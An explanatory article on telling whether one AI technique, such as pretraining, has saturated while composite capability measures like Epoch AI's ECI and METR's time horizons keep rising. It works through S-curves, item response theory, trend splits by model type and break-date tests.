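# Detecting the Saturation of One AI Technique While Overall Capability Measures Still Rise

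## How one technique can stall while overall AI progress continues

Forecasters usually track progress in artificial intelligence by the score of the best model available at each date. Several techniques raise that score at once. A technique's returns curve describes how much models improve as more computing power ("compute"), data, human effort or other inputs go into it. A technique has reached saturation when further input yields much less improvement than its earlier returns curve implied. The best score can keep rising at the same rate when that happens, because another technique may by then be producing the gains. Detecting saturation therefore requires evidence about the individual techniques.

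The techniques discussed here are those used to build large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. The longest-running debate has been about pretraining, the first stage of training, which several observers thought had stalled between 2023 and 2025.

### How language models improve

In pretraining, a developer trains a model on a very large body of text and code to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes this as training a compressor, since a program that predicts a text well can also store it in less space. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks most other methods only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. The resulting base model can continue almost any document, but it makes a poor assistant.

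Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's preferences to improve a language model. People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and training then pushes the language model towards answers that the second model scores highly. The score only approximates human judgement, so beyond some point, more training raises the score without improving the answers.

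Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned scorer with an automatic check, such as whether a sum is right or a program passes its tests. The model makes many attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, describes RLHF as a short, thin stage and says RLVR can run for much longer because its rewards can't be gamed. Models that have gone through a lot of RLVR write out long chains of thought before they answer and are usually called reasoning models.

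Inference compute, the computation a model uses while answering, is another source of improvement. A model can think for longer, or make several attempts and keep the best, with no change to its parameters. This adds to the cost of every question, whereas a developer pays for training once. The think tank CFG points out that longer thinking also helps training, because it makes correct answers more likely and so gives reinforcement learning more of them to reinforce.

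### Measuring one stage and measuring the whole

Pretraining has its own measure, the pretraining loss or log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester looks up the probability the model assigns to each token given the preceding ones, such as "chocolate" after "I really like", then takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability and averages the results. Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 0.05, "like" 0.20 and "chocolate" 0.02. The negative logarithms are 3.00, 1.61 and 3.91, so the loss is 2.84. Doubling only the probability of "chocolate", to 0.04, would improve the loss to 2.61. The test text has to be new to the model, which could otherwise do well from memory. Code is easier to predict than the example sentence. On a test set from OpenAI's own code, Pachocki puts GPT-4's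 loss at about 0.91, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 40% for a typical correct token.

The loss is useful here because it is narrow. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, stresses that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants.

A composite index merges results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks, into one score per model, using a statistical method that places models and benchmarks on a common scale. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. Such a score reflects what the finished model can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress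 on the ECI and two other measures sped up around the arrival of reasoning models. But heavier reinforcement learning, larger inference compute and written-out reasoning were all introduced within the same few months, and their effects cannot be separated using the overall trend.

Recording only the best model at each date can also hide progress in base models. A new base model may be much better than the previous one and still not appear in the record, because a reasoning model already scores higher.

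Measures of a single technique and of overall capability can diverge widely. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which have roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Someone tracking only the loss would have missed this fast progress, while the score alone would not have shown that pretraining had almost no part in it.

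### Two S-curves under one line

Many technologies improve along an S-curve: slowly, then fast, then slowly again as they approach a limit. The Taipei Times (2024) gives the aeroplane as an example, with jets providing a leap forward after propellers. Now let two techniques follow such curves, one four years behind the other, and let overall capability be their sum:

A(t) = 50 / (1 + e^(−(t − 2)))

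B(t) = 50 / (1 + e^(−(t − 6)))

Here t is the time in years, and each technique can contribute at most 50 points.

| Year | Technique A | Technique B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 0.1 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 25.0 | 0.9 | 25.9 |
| 4 | 44.0 | 6.0 | 50.0 |
| 6 | 49.1 | 25.0 | 74.1 |
| 8 | 49.9 | 44.0 | 93.9 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 49.1 | 99.1 |

The total rises by 24.1 points between year 2 and year 4, and by another 24.1 between year 4 and year 6. Technique A contributes 19.0 points of the first rise, about four fifths, but only 5.1 points of the second, about one fifth. Because the two rises are equal, a forecaster who measures the total every two years sees a straight line.

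Yearly readings show only a faint trace of technique A's stall. The gains from year 2 to year 6 are 13.0, 11.1, 11.1 and 13.0 points, and an error of a point or two in the scores would hide the dip. Technique B causes the slowdown in the total after year 6. A forecaster who took that slowdown as the moment when A stalled would be about four years late. One who extended the straight line from year 6 would have expected 122 points by year 10, although the system can never exceed 100.

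In practice, the gains from different techniques don't simply add up. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) models the reward a system reaches after reinforcement learning as a function of the pretrained model's size, the amount of text it was trained on, and the compute spent on reinforcement learning. If that is right, some of the gains that appear to come from reinforcement learning are due to pretraining, and a stall in pretraining could later reduce the gains from reinforcement learning. Pretraining's share of the overall rise then depends partly on how one chooses to divide the credit.

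An approximate split of this kind is still possible with real models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov fitted a linear formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose parameters anyone can download) released between January 2025 and July 2026. The formula predicts a model's ECI score from its release date and its base model's loss. At a fixed loss, the score still rises by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so about half of the pace (52%, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%) did not come through better pretraining loss. The release date stands in for everything other than loss that changed during that period, and Ivanov is unsure whether the figure applies to the leading companies' closed models.

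### Four conditions that look like a plateau

Even when a forecaster has a chart for one technique alone, a flat line on it could have several causes. Imagine a technique in which each tenfold increase in compute has cut the loss by a tenth, from 1.000 to 0.900, then 0.810, then 0.729. The forecaster sees only these models' benchmark scores, plotted by date, and the latest score is hardly better than the one before. Any of the following could explain that chart.

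| Condition | Compute since the last model | Loss the earlier curve predicts | Loss observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | ten times as much | 0.656 | 0.706 |
| Shrinking gains, as predicted | twice as much | 0.706 | 0.706 |
| Input pause | unchanged | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Ceiling of the measure | ten times as much | 0.656 | 0.656 |

The observed loss misses the prediction only under saturation. To detect saturation, a forecaster therefore needs a curve from earlier models and a decent estimate of what went into the new one. A single miss is weak evidence, since a training run can go wrong. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow ran this kind of check on GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained with ten times the pretraining compute of GPT-4. The curve came from eight Llama 3 models. Meta released them within eight months of 2024, too short a time for training methods to improve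 much, so the differences between them mostly reflect compute. GPT-4.5 was on or slightly above the extrapolated trend. That is evidence against saturation at that scale, though the check compared an OpenAI model with a curve from Meta's models.

The second row of the table describes a technique that is working exactly as it always has. Wolfe, in *Scaling Laws for LLMs*, defines a scaling law as an equation for how a model's test loss falls as some quantity, such as training compute, increases. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, notes that these laws make progress predictable despite diminishing returns. For the imaginary technique, going from 1 unit of compute to 10 lowered the loss by 0.100, while doubling from 1,000 units to 2,000 lowers it by only 0.023. Progress therefore appears to slow when loss is plotted by date. But when loss is plotted against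 the logarithm of compute, the new point falls on the old curve, which is the sign that the technique is still working as before.

Whether a slowdown looks like saturation depends partly on which curve the forecaster drew beforehand. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits an S-curve to the share of problems a model solves as reinforcement learning compute grows, whereas pretraining research normally uses a power law, a curve of steadily shrinking gains. An S-curve forecast already includes flattening at high compute, but a forecaster who had run a straight line through the steep middle stretch would report saturation from the same data.

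In an input pause, developers stop increasing a technique's inputs, so nobody has tested whether more would still bring gains. Records or estimates of compute, data and spending can provide evidence of a pause. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI was concentrating on the later training stages. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that continuing the earlier GPT trend would have required pretraining with about 10^27 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps used to measure compute. A flat pretraining trend across those two models can't show how much the larger run would have improved performance.

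A common reason to pause scaling a technique is that another offers better returns, and such a pause is easy to confuse with saturation. Karpathy writes in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that RLVR offered so much capability per dollar that it "gobbled up the compute" meant for pretraining. When a developer shifts compute this way, pretraining may still follow its earlier returns curve. The clearest evidence comes when the developer resumes scaling it. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fit a trend in which OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, interprets the slow period as a failure by OpenAI to scale up pretraining, followed by a catch-up. Whatever the right explanation, the loss would not have started falling faster if the returns to pretraining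 had run out for good.

Scores can level off because of a limit in the benchmark rather than in the technique. A benchmark score cannot exceed 100%, and near the top even a much better model changes only a few answers. Analysts can check for this by running the same models on a harder test or using a measure with more room to improve, such as the loss. If the models spread out again, the ceiling was in the benchmark. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) repeats an earlier analysis of the "slow death of scaling" on two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. On many tasks in the older version, the best models had similar scores. On the newer version, results varied widely by task, so the conclusion about scaling depended partly on which tests the analyst chose.

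Forecasters need to know why a chart is flat because each cause implies a different future. If the technique has saturated, another tenfold increase in compute will add little, and further progress has to come from somewhere else. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which splits capability into a base part and a reasoning part, arrives at the question of whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning. Its model predicts that capabilities will level off in the near future. If the gains are shrinking at the expected rate, the cost of further gains can be calculated, and the forecast becomes one about budgets. If inputs have paused, the line can drop steeply once spending resumes, and more steeply still if several years of new chips and research go into a single run. A hundredfold increase would take the imaginary technique from 0.729 to 0.590 in one step. If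 the benchmark has hit its ceiling, the models have kept improving, and a forecaster who takes the flat chart for a stall is already wrong about the present.

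## How composite capability measures are built and what they hide

When a benchmark reaches its ceiling, forecasters have to measure further progress with harder tests, but 60% on a hard test can't be compared directly with 90% on an easy one. Examiners have the same problem when candidates sit different papers. The usual statistical solution is item response theory, which uses the whole pattern of results to estimate every test-taker's ability and every test's difficulty together. Two widely used measures of AI progress are based on versions of it. They are the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

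### Estimating ability from test scores

The basic equation gives the probability that a model answers a question correctly:

P(correct) = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each AI model has an ability, θ, and each test has a difficulty, b, on the same scale. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty gets half the questions right. The test's discrimination, a, is how steeply the score rises with ability around that point. With a = 2, a model one unit above the difficulty gets 88% right and a model one unit below it gets 12%. With a = 0.5, the scores are 62% and 38%, so the test separates the two models much less sharply.

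The function σ is the logistic curve. Inverting it gives the log-odds of a score P, ln(P / (1 − P)) = a(θ − b).

Suppose that model X scores 73% on an easy benchmark, E, and model Y scores 95%. On a harder benchmark, H, they score 12% and 27%. The log-odds are 1 and 3 on E, and −2 and −1 on H. That makes four scores for six unknowns: two abilities, two difficulties and two discriminations. The ability scale has no natural zero or unit, however, so the analyst can fix two of the unknowns at will. Setting X's ability to 0 and Y's to 1 gives, for each benchmark:

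a = (log-odds of Y) − (log-odds of X)

b = −(log-odds of X) / a

Benchmark E then has a discrimination of 2 and a difficulty of −0.5, and benchmark H has a discrimination of 1 and a difficulty of 2. The gap between X and Y is 1 only because the analyst made it the unit, so distances become informative only with a third model. If model Z scores 73% on H, its log-odds are 1 and its ability is 2 + 1/1 = 3, so Z is twice as far above Y as Y is above X.

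### Joining benchmarks that no model has taken together

By the time model Z comes out, benchmark E is too easy to be worth running. Testers use a new benchmark, J, but don't run it on models X and Y, which are outdated. They run benchmarks H and J on a fourth model, W.

| Model | Benchmark E | Benchmark H | Benchmark J | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 73% | 12% | not run | 0 |
| Y | 95% | 27% | not run | 1 |
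| Z | not run | 73% | 12% | 3 |
| W | not run | 88% | 50% | 4 |

Model W's score on benchmark H puts its ability at 4. W gets half of benchmark J right, so J's difficulty is also 4, and model Z's score on J then fixes J's discrimination at 2. No model has taken both J and benchmark E, but J still comes out 4.5 units harder than E because H shares models with each of them.

The ECI does this on a large scale, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Real scores are noisy and far outnumber the unknowns, so the software finds the values that fit best overall. According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, a model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score. Epoch AI has added older benchmarks, which widens the range of difficulty. The method fits all the results together, so new ones can slightly change the score of a model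 that nobody has retested. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, changed the fitting method to get better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

The last step changes only the scale. Epoch AI stretches and shifts the raw abilities so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. If Y and Z were those two models, X would score 120 and W would score 160.

### How METR turns task results into a time horizon

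METR's measure expresses an AI's ability in terms of how long tasks take people. The tasks all involve software and range from small computer operations to machine-learning research problems, each with written instructions and an automatic scorer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR estimates these times. Typically about four software engineers attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR uses an expert's estimate instead, because too few people succeeded or the measurement failed for some other reason.

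Each AI model then attempts each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, and METR fits a curve for that model:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, α reflects the model's ability, and β is how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the log-odds are zero, so log₂(t) = α/β. A model with α = 4 and β = 0.8 has a horizon of 2^5, or 32 minutes. On the same curve, it has an 18% chance of succeeding at a two-hour task and reaches 80% reliability only on tasks of about 10 minutes.

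This is nearly the item response equation, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty. The calculation doesn't use the time the AI takes or its release date, so the exponential growth on METR's well-known chart is a finding and isn't built in by the fitting method. The ECI isn't tied to an outside quantity such as human time. As Nguyen and Fithian point out, this lets it combine many kinds of benchmark but makes it harder to interpret.

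### Two reanalyses of the time-horizon data

METR's equation assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. In October 2026, Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and used METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs to fit a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty for an AI. The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for an AI. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on the chart.

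The two versions of the model predicted held-out results better than the straight-line version on all 12 accuracy scores. Much of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which are mostly from GPT-4's generation. For the strongest AIs, the methods give nearly the same results.

Their method estimates each AI's ability before converting it into minutes. Once rescaled, those raw abilities match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than their own corrected horizons do. So METR's chart may in practice show ability on METR's tasks, with minutes and hours as somewhat unreliable labels. If so, the chart is still useful for following progress, but a figure such as "30 minutes" is less reliable when taken literally.

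*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested a different weakness, which is that METR treats the times people take to complete tasks as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 12-hour horizon could be 5 or 28 hours. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

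The doubling time is so stable because the chart uses a logarithmic scale. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, correcting them moves every point up by the same distance and leaves the slope unchanged. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to stronger engineers, and the public data can't rule this out.

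### Why capabilities are getting harder to measure

Errors in the long tasks matter more each year because the newest models fail at few other tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's suite was almost exhausted in March 2026. The time horizon estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks of that length, and their human completion times were more often guesses than those of shorter tasks. The ends of the interval are 3.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress if the horizon doubles every four months, so the interval could hide a stall of several months.

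More long tasks would help, but they are expensive. *We’re actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the cost of designing the tasks. A reply under the forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that tasks also become less realistic as they get longer. Work that takes a person several days usually depends on other people and outside information, which a self-contained test leaves out.

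METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast and getting harder to measure. They use both the time horizon and a newer index, the MCI, which has its own modelling method. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report by MIT Technology Review, says the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

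The models did worse on the new tasks that call for judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which may explain the gap. If so, a suite made up only of checkable tasks overstates how widely that technique works. But two tasks are a small sample, and the results on both depend on human opinion.

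### How a composite can conceal a stalled technique

Charting only the best model at each date can hide a stall in base models as easily as it can hide progress. The scores below are hypothetical.

| Year | Best base model | Best reasoning model | Best model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 | none yet | 120 |
| 2 | 130 | 128 | 130 |
| 3 | 131 | 140 | 140 |
| 4 | 131 | 150 | 150 |

The last column rises by 10 points every year. Base models nearly stop improving after year 2, exactly when reasoning models overtake them. From then on, base models don't affect the chart.

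Taking the maximum also turns measurement error into apparent progress. Suppose all techniques have stalled, so that every new model has the same true ability, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. On average, the highest of 4 scores will be 2.1 points above the true level and the highest of 16 will be 3.5 points above it, so the record will tend to rise as companies release more models.

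An index that takes each model at its best setting will rise when developers allow more inference compute, even if training has contributed nothing new. Improvements to the harness, the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work, have the same effect. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the practical improvement in AI coding between April and December 2025 came from two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. METR tests neither. It runs most models in its own standard harness, which understates what programmers can do with the models but makes a stall in training easier to detect, because it keeps gains from better harnesses out of the trend.

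When testers replace an exhausted benchmark, the meaning of the score can change without a visible break. If E in the earlier example tests general knowledge and J tests mathematical reasoning, the abilities of X and Y rest partly on knowledge, while the step from Z to W rests on H and J. Even if knowledge had stopped improving after Z, W would still be a full unit ahead on the index. METR also changed its suite in version 1.1, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* reports that METR's estimate of the pace became much faster with the update. Such a change can come partly from the tasks and partly from the models.

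Some benchmarks also count for far more than others. In the standard item response model, the information a benchmark gives about a model's ability is a²P(1 − P). For model Z, this is 0.42 for J, 0.20 for H and 0.004 for E, so J counts about twice as much as H and more than a hundred times as much as E. These weights follow from which benchmarks happen to separate the current models, not from anyone's choice.

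If those tests are mostly about code and mathematics, the index will mostly follow the techniques that improve those skills. Epoch AI warns that its own finding of accelerated progress relies largely on data from programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for reinforcement learning, and that progress on harder-to-check work may not have sped up as much. Epoch AI also publishes separate scores by subject, which help a little. For example, a model can score 160 in mathematics and 155 overall. But because Epoch AI scales every subject to the level of the general index, the scores show which models are relatively strong in mathematics better than they show whether mathematical ability has advanced faster than everything else.

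### The objection that capability has no vertical axis

To say that a technique is slowing down, a forecaster has to compare gains at different levels of capability. That requires a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, just as one degree Celsius is always the same difference in temperature. Critics of these charts argue that AI capability has no such scale. Test results can show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the statistician's assumptions.

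The four imaginary models illustrate the problem. Their abilities came from the logistic curve, which is symmetrical. Statisticians also use a lopsided S-curve, P = 1 − exp(−e^(a(θ − b))), which approaches 100% faster than it leaves zero. Both curves fit all eight scores in the table exactly. With Y and Z at 130 and 150 again, the gains work out as follows:

| Step | Logistic curve | Lopsided curve |
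|---|---|---|
| X to Y | 10.0 points | 12.6 points |
| Y to Z | 20.0 points | 20.0 points |
| Z to W | 10.0 points | 6.7 points |

The last step is as large as the first under the logistic curve but only about half as large under the other curve, which might lead a forecaster to report diminishing returns. More overlapping results would rule out some curves, but the analyst would still have to assume that a single shape fits every benchmark.

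METR's time-horizon axis has yet another spacing. When the ECI was launched, 5 points on it corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, a steady gain of 10 ECI points a year is a fourfold increase in the time horizon every year, so readers may see steady progress on one chart and an explosion on the other. Neither scale measures what people ultimately care about. If a translation system's error rate falls from 10% to 5%, a publisher still needs a proofreader. A later fall from 1% to almost nothing looks small on a test but might save the publisher the proofreader's salary.

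Epoch AI accepts part of this. It describes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) as linear, so in theory 10 points should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but adds that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. A reader's comment on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if AI progress is linear, the ECI is more likely to show it as linear than the logarithm of the time horizon is, because the ECI draws on more data and more varied data. Variety protects against the quirks of a single test, but it can't justify the logistic curve that Epoch AI applies to every test.

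Some signs of a stall don't depend on how the axis is spaced. If a technique brings no gain, its line is flat on every scale. A sudden change of pace is almost as robust a sign. Let y be the score and g(y) any smooth, rising transformation of it. The pace on the new axis is g′(y) × dy/dt. The score is practically the same just before and just after the change, so g′(y) is too, and a pace that halves on one axis also halves on the other. The exception is an axis that bends sharply at that same score. The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found has something close to such a bend at each edge, so a sudden change in literal time horizons near 2 or 30 minutes would be suspect.

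Comparisons over the same part of the scale are also safe. Suppose raising a model's score from 140 to 145 takes ten times the compute through pretraining but only twice as much through reinforcement learning. That is a real difference between the two techniques for this model, however much capability those 5 points represent.

A gradual slowdown is still open to the objection that it reflects the choice of scale. Stretching the upper part of an axis can straighten a gentle bend, and compressing it can create one. This is a problem because a technique on an S-curve slows gradually. A forecaster can check whether the bend appears on both the ECI and the time horizon. But both include many coding tasks, and their designers keep choosing tasks that separate the latest models, so the two measures could agree because they share a distortion.

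## Splitting the overall trend by model type and by developer

A chart of the best model at each date mixes techniques and companies. The simplest way to separate them is to sort the models into groups and fit a line to each. If one group uses a technique and the other doesn't, the gap between the lines and the difference in their slopes give a first estimate of what the technique adds.

### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

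The ECI scores that Epoch AI publishes can be used to split the trend by model type. Among models without long reasoning, the record rose from 126.19 points (GPT-4, March 2023) to 137.63 (GPT-4.5, February 2025), an average of 5.8 points a year over 1.96 years. Among reasoning models, it rose from 136.64 (OpenAI's o1-mini, September 2024) to 162.48 (Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, June 2026), an average of 14.9 points a year over 1.74 years. Epoch AI fitted a line through all the record-setting models in each group, 10 without reasoning and 13 with it, and got slopes of 6 and 14 points a year.

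The agreement is partly luck, because a slope drawn through two models depends heavily on which two. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 126.51 in February 2024, only 0.3 points more than GPT-4 almost a year earlier. From Claude 3 Opus to GPT-4.5, the record rose by 11.1 points in a year. The non-reasoning models were therefore nearly flat for a year and then improved almost as fast as the reasoning models did later, so the average of 6 points a year matches neither period. Error in GPT-4's score may explain some of the flat year. The score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, and OpenAI's June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored only 121.9. Even so, part of the speed-up that people credit to reasoning seems to have happened in models that didn't use it.

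### Testing the split against other curves

Two lines always fit past data at least as well as one, so a good fit is no evidence that the split is real. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI therefore judged each curve by how well it predicted the results of models that had not been used to fit it. It tried eight curves on each of four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning programming tasks.

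| Curve | Equation | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | two separate lines | A jump and a new pace with reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | one line, or two that meet | At most one change of pace, at a date found from the data |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Pace rises steadily |
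| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | Pace rises as a power of time |
| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Pace grows by a fixed percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Score becomes infinite at a finite date |

The test is called expanding-window cross-validation. The analyst fits each curve to the data up to some date, measures the error in its predictions for later models, then adds one more observation and repeats. For the ECI, the first window ended in June 2024. Epoch AI decided in advance to rank the curves mainly by their average error over the six months after each window.

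The scores above are enough for one round of this. Suppose a forecaster in August 2025, just after GPT-5 scored 150, wants to predict the best score for June 2026. A line from GPT-4 to GPT-5 has a slope of 9.9 points per year and predicts 158.3. A line through reasoning models only, from o1-mini to GPT-5, has a slope of 14.8 points per year and predicts 162.4. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, which is 0.1 points above the reasoning-only prediction and 4.2 above the other.

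Splitting the trend by model type also did best in the full study on three of the four measures, the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. On these, reasoning models came with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The conclusion held when Epoch AI used only the main numbered releases of three companies, and when it filled in daily values so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. But several of the accelerating curves did nearly as well. Epoch AI reran the comparison while dropping observations, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the winner in at least 5% of the reruns. Enough curves passed that Epoch AI can't tell what mathematical form the acceleration takes.

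The split also benefited from hindsight. Nobody could have sorted models into these two groups before the first reasoning model existed, so the split's success doesn't mean that a forecaster in early 2024 would have seen the change coming.

Only WeirdML showed no sign of acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not used reinforcement learning to train models for these conditions. If so, WeirdML is a rough control group, because its steady rise would come mostly from techniques other than the new technique, and a stall in those other techniques would show up there first. However, WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which is too little to rule out a change of pace.

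### Finding the date of a break

Instead of sorting the models in advance, an analyst can search for the date when the pace changed. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI used 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, of which 17 had set a new record on the ECI. For each of 5,000 possible dates, it fitted two lines that meet at that date. The date with the smallest sum of squared errors was April 8, 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it.

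The search always finds a best date, even in data with no break, so the analyst also has to ask whether two lines are worth having. A common way to decide is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = −2 ln L + k ln n

Here L is the likelihood of the data under the fitted model, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of data points. A lower value is better. The first term falls as the fit improves, and the second adds ln n for each parameter, which is about 2.8 with 17 data points.

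A single line has two parameters, a level and a slope. The broken line has four, because it adds a second slope and the date of the break. Epoch AI reports a BIC, where lower is better, of 50.4 for the single line and 47.0 for the broken one. Without BIC's penalties for parameters, these figures are 44.7 and 35.7. The break therefore improves the fit by 9.0 but adds 5.7 in penalties, for a net improvement of 3.4 after rounding. Epoch AI converts this into a Bayes factor of 5.7, which means the data are nearly six times as probable with a break as without one. When it resampled the 17 points at random, BIC favoured the break about 80% of the time.

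That is decent but not overwhelming evidence, and the test slightly favors the broken line. Choosing the best of 5,000 dates gives that line many chances to fit noise, and counting the date as one parameter may not fully correct for this. Counting it as two would shrink the broken line's advantage to 0.6, and counting it as three would make the single line score better.

The April 8 date is very uncertain, with a 90% interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Even that interval ends before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* raises the same puzzle about time horizons. A fit puts the start of the faster trend in February or March 2024, and several models that don't reason at length already lie on it. Epoch AI's own fit to METR's data puts the break in October.

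The discrepancy may come partly from requiring the two lines to meet. In Epoch AI's later fits to separate groups, the reasoning line starts 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024. Extended backwards, it crosses the other line in early February 2024, seven months before any reasoning model came out. A fit that allows no jump has to steepen early to reach the higher scores, so it tends to place the break in spring 2024 even if the pace changed only in the autumn. But the scores after Claude 3 Opus show that non-reasoning models were already improving quickly by spring, so an early break may also be correct, and the ECI data alone can't determine which explanation is right.

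The method also can't detect a break that has just happened, and this limitation matters more for anyone looking for a current stall. Epoch AI searched for breaks only between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the dates, which is sensible because a line through two or three points at the end of a series can have almost any slope.

### When a group stops receiving new models

Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, so its non-reasoning series ends in February 2025. A chart that carried the last record forward would stay at 137.63 for the next eighteen months, which would look like a plateau in non-reasoning models.

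The data don't support that reading. GPT-4.5, the last model in the series, was 2.1 points above the fitted line. Some companies also kept releasing models that answer without long reasoning, and Epoch AI's table includes several. One of these, Kimi K2 from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 140.58 in July 2025, above the 137.9 that results from extending the old line to that date.

These later models come mostly from developers with smaller budgets or from product lines meant to be cheap, so they can't show what the leading American companies would have achieved if they had kept building the same kind of model. Even if the later models' scores had been flat, an input pause could have been the cause. When a group has no new models, its line on the chart should end at the last one.

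### Pairs of models with the same base

Lines fitted to two groups compare different models from different companies and dates. Comparing a matched pair, two models that share a base model but only one of which was trained to reason at length, removes most of those differences. Epoch AI's table contains at least four such pairs.

| Pair | Without long reasoning | With long reasoning | Difference | Days between releases |
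|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 133.12 | 139.72 | 6.60 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 135.16 | 136.19 | 1.03 | 41 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct and Thinking, July 2025 | 139.03 | 144.77 | 5.74 | 0 |
| Kimi K2 and K2 Thinking | 140.58 | 146.11 | 5.53 | 117 |

Google's Flash Thinking was an early experimental model, which may explain its small gain. In the other three pairs, reasoning added about 6 points, roughly what non-reasoning models gained in a year. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 6.1 × 10²³ operations to turn V3 into R1, only about 18% of the compute it had used for V3.

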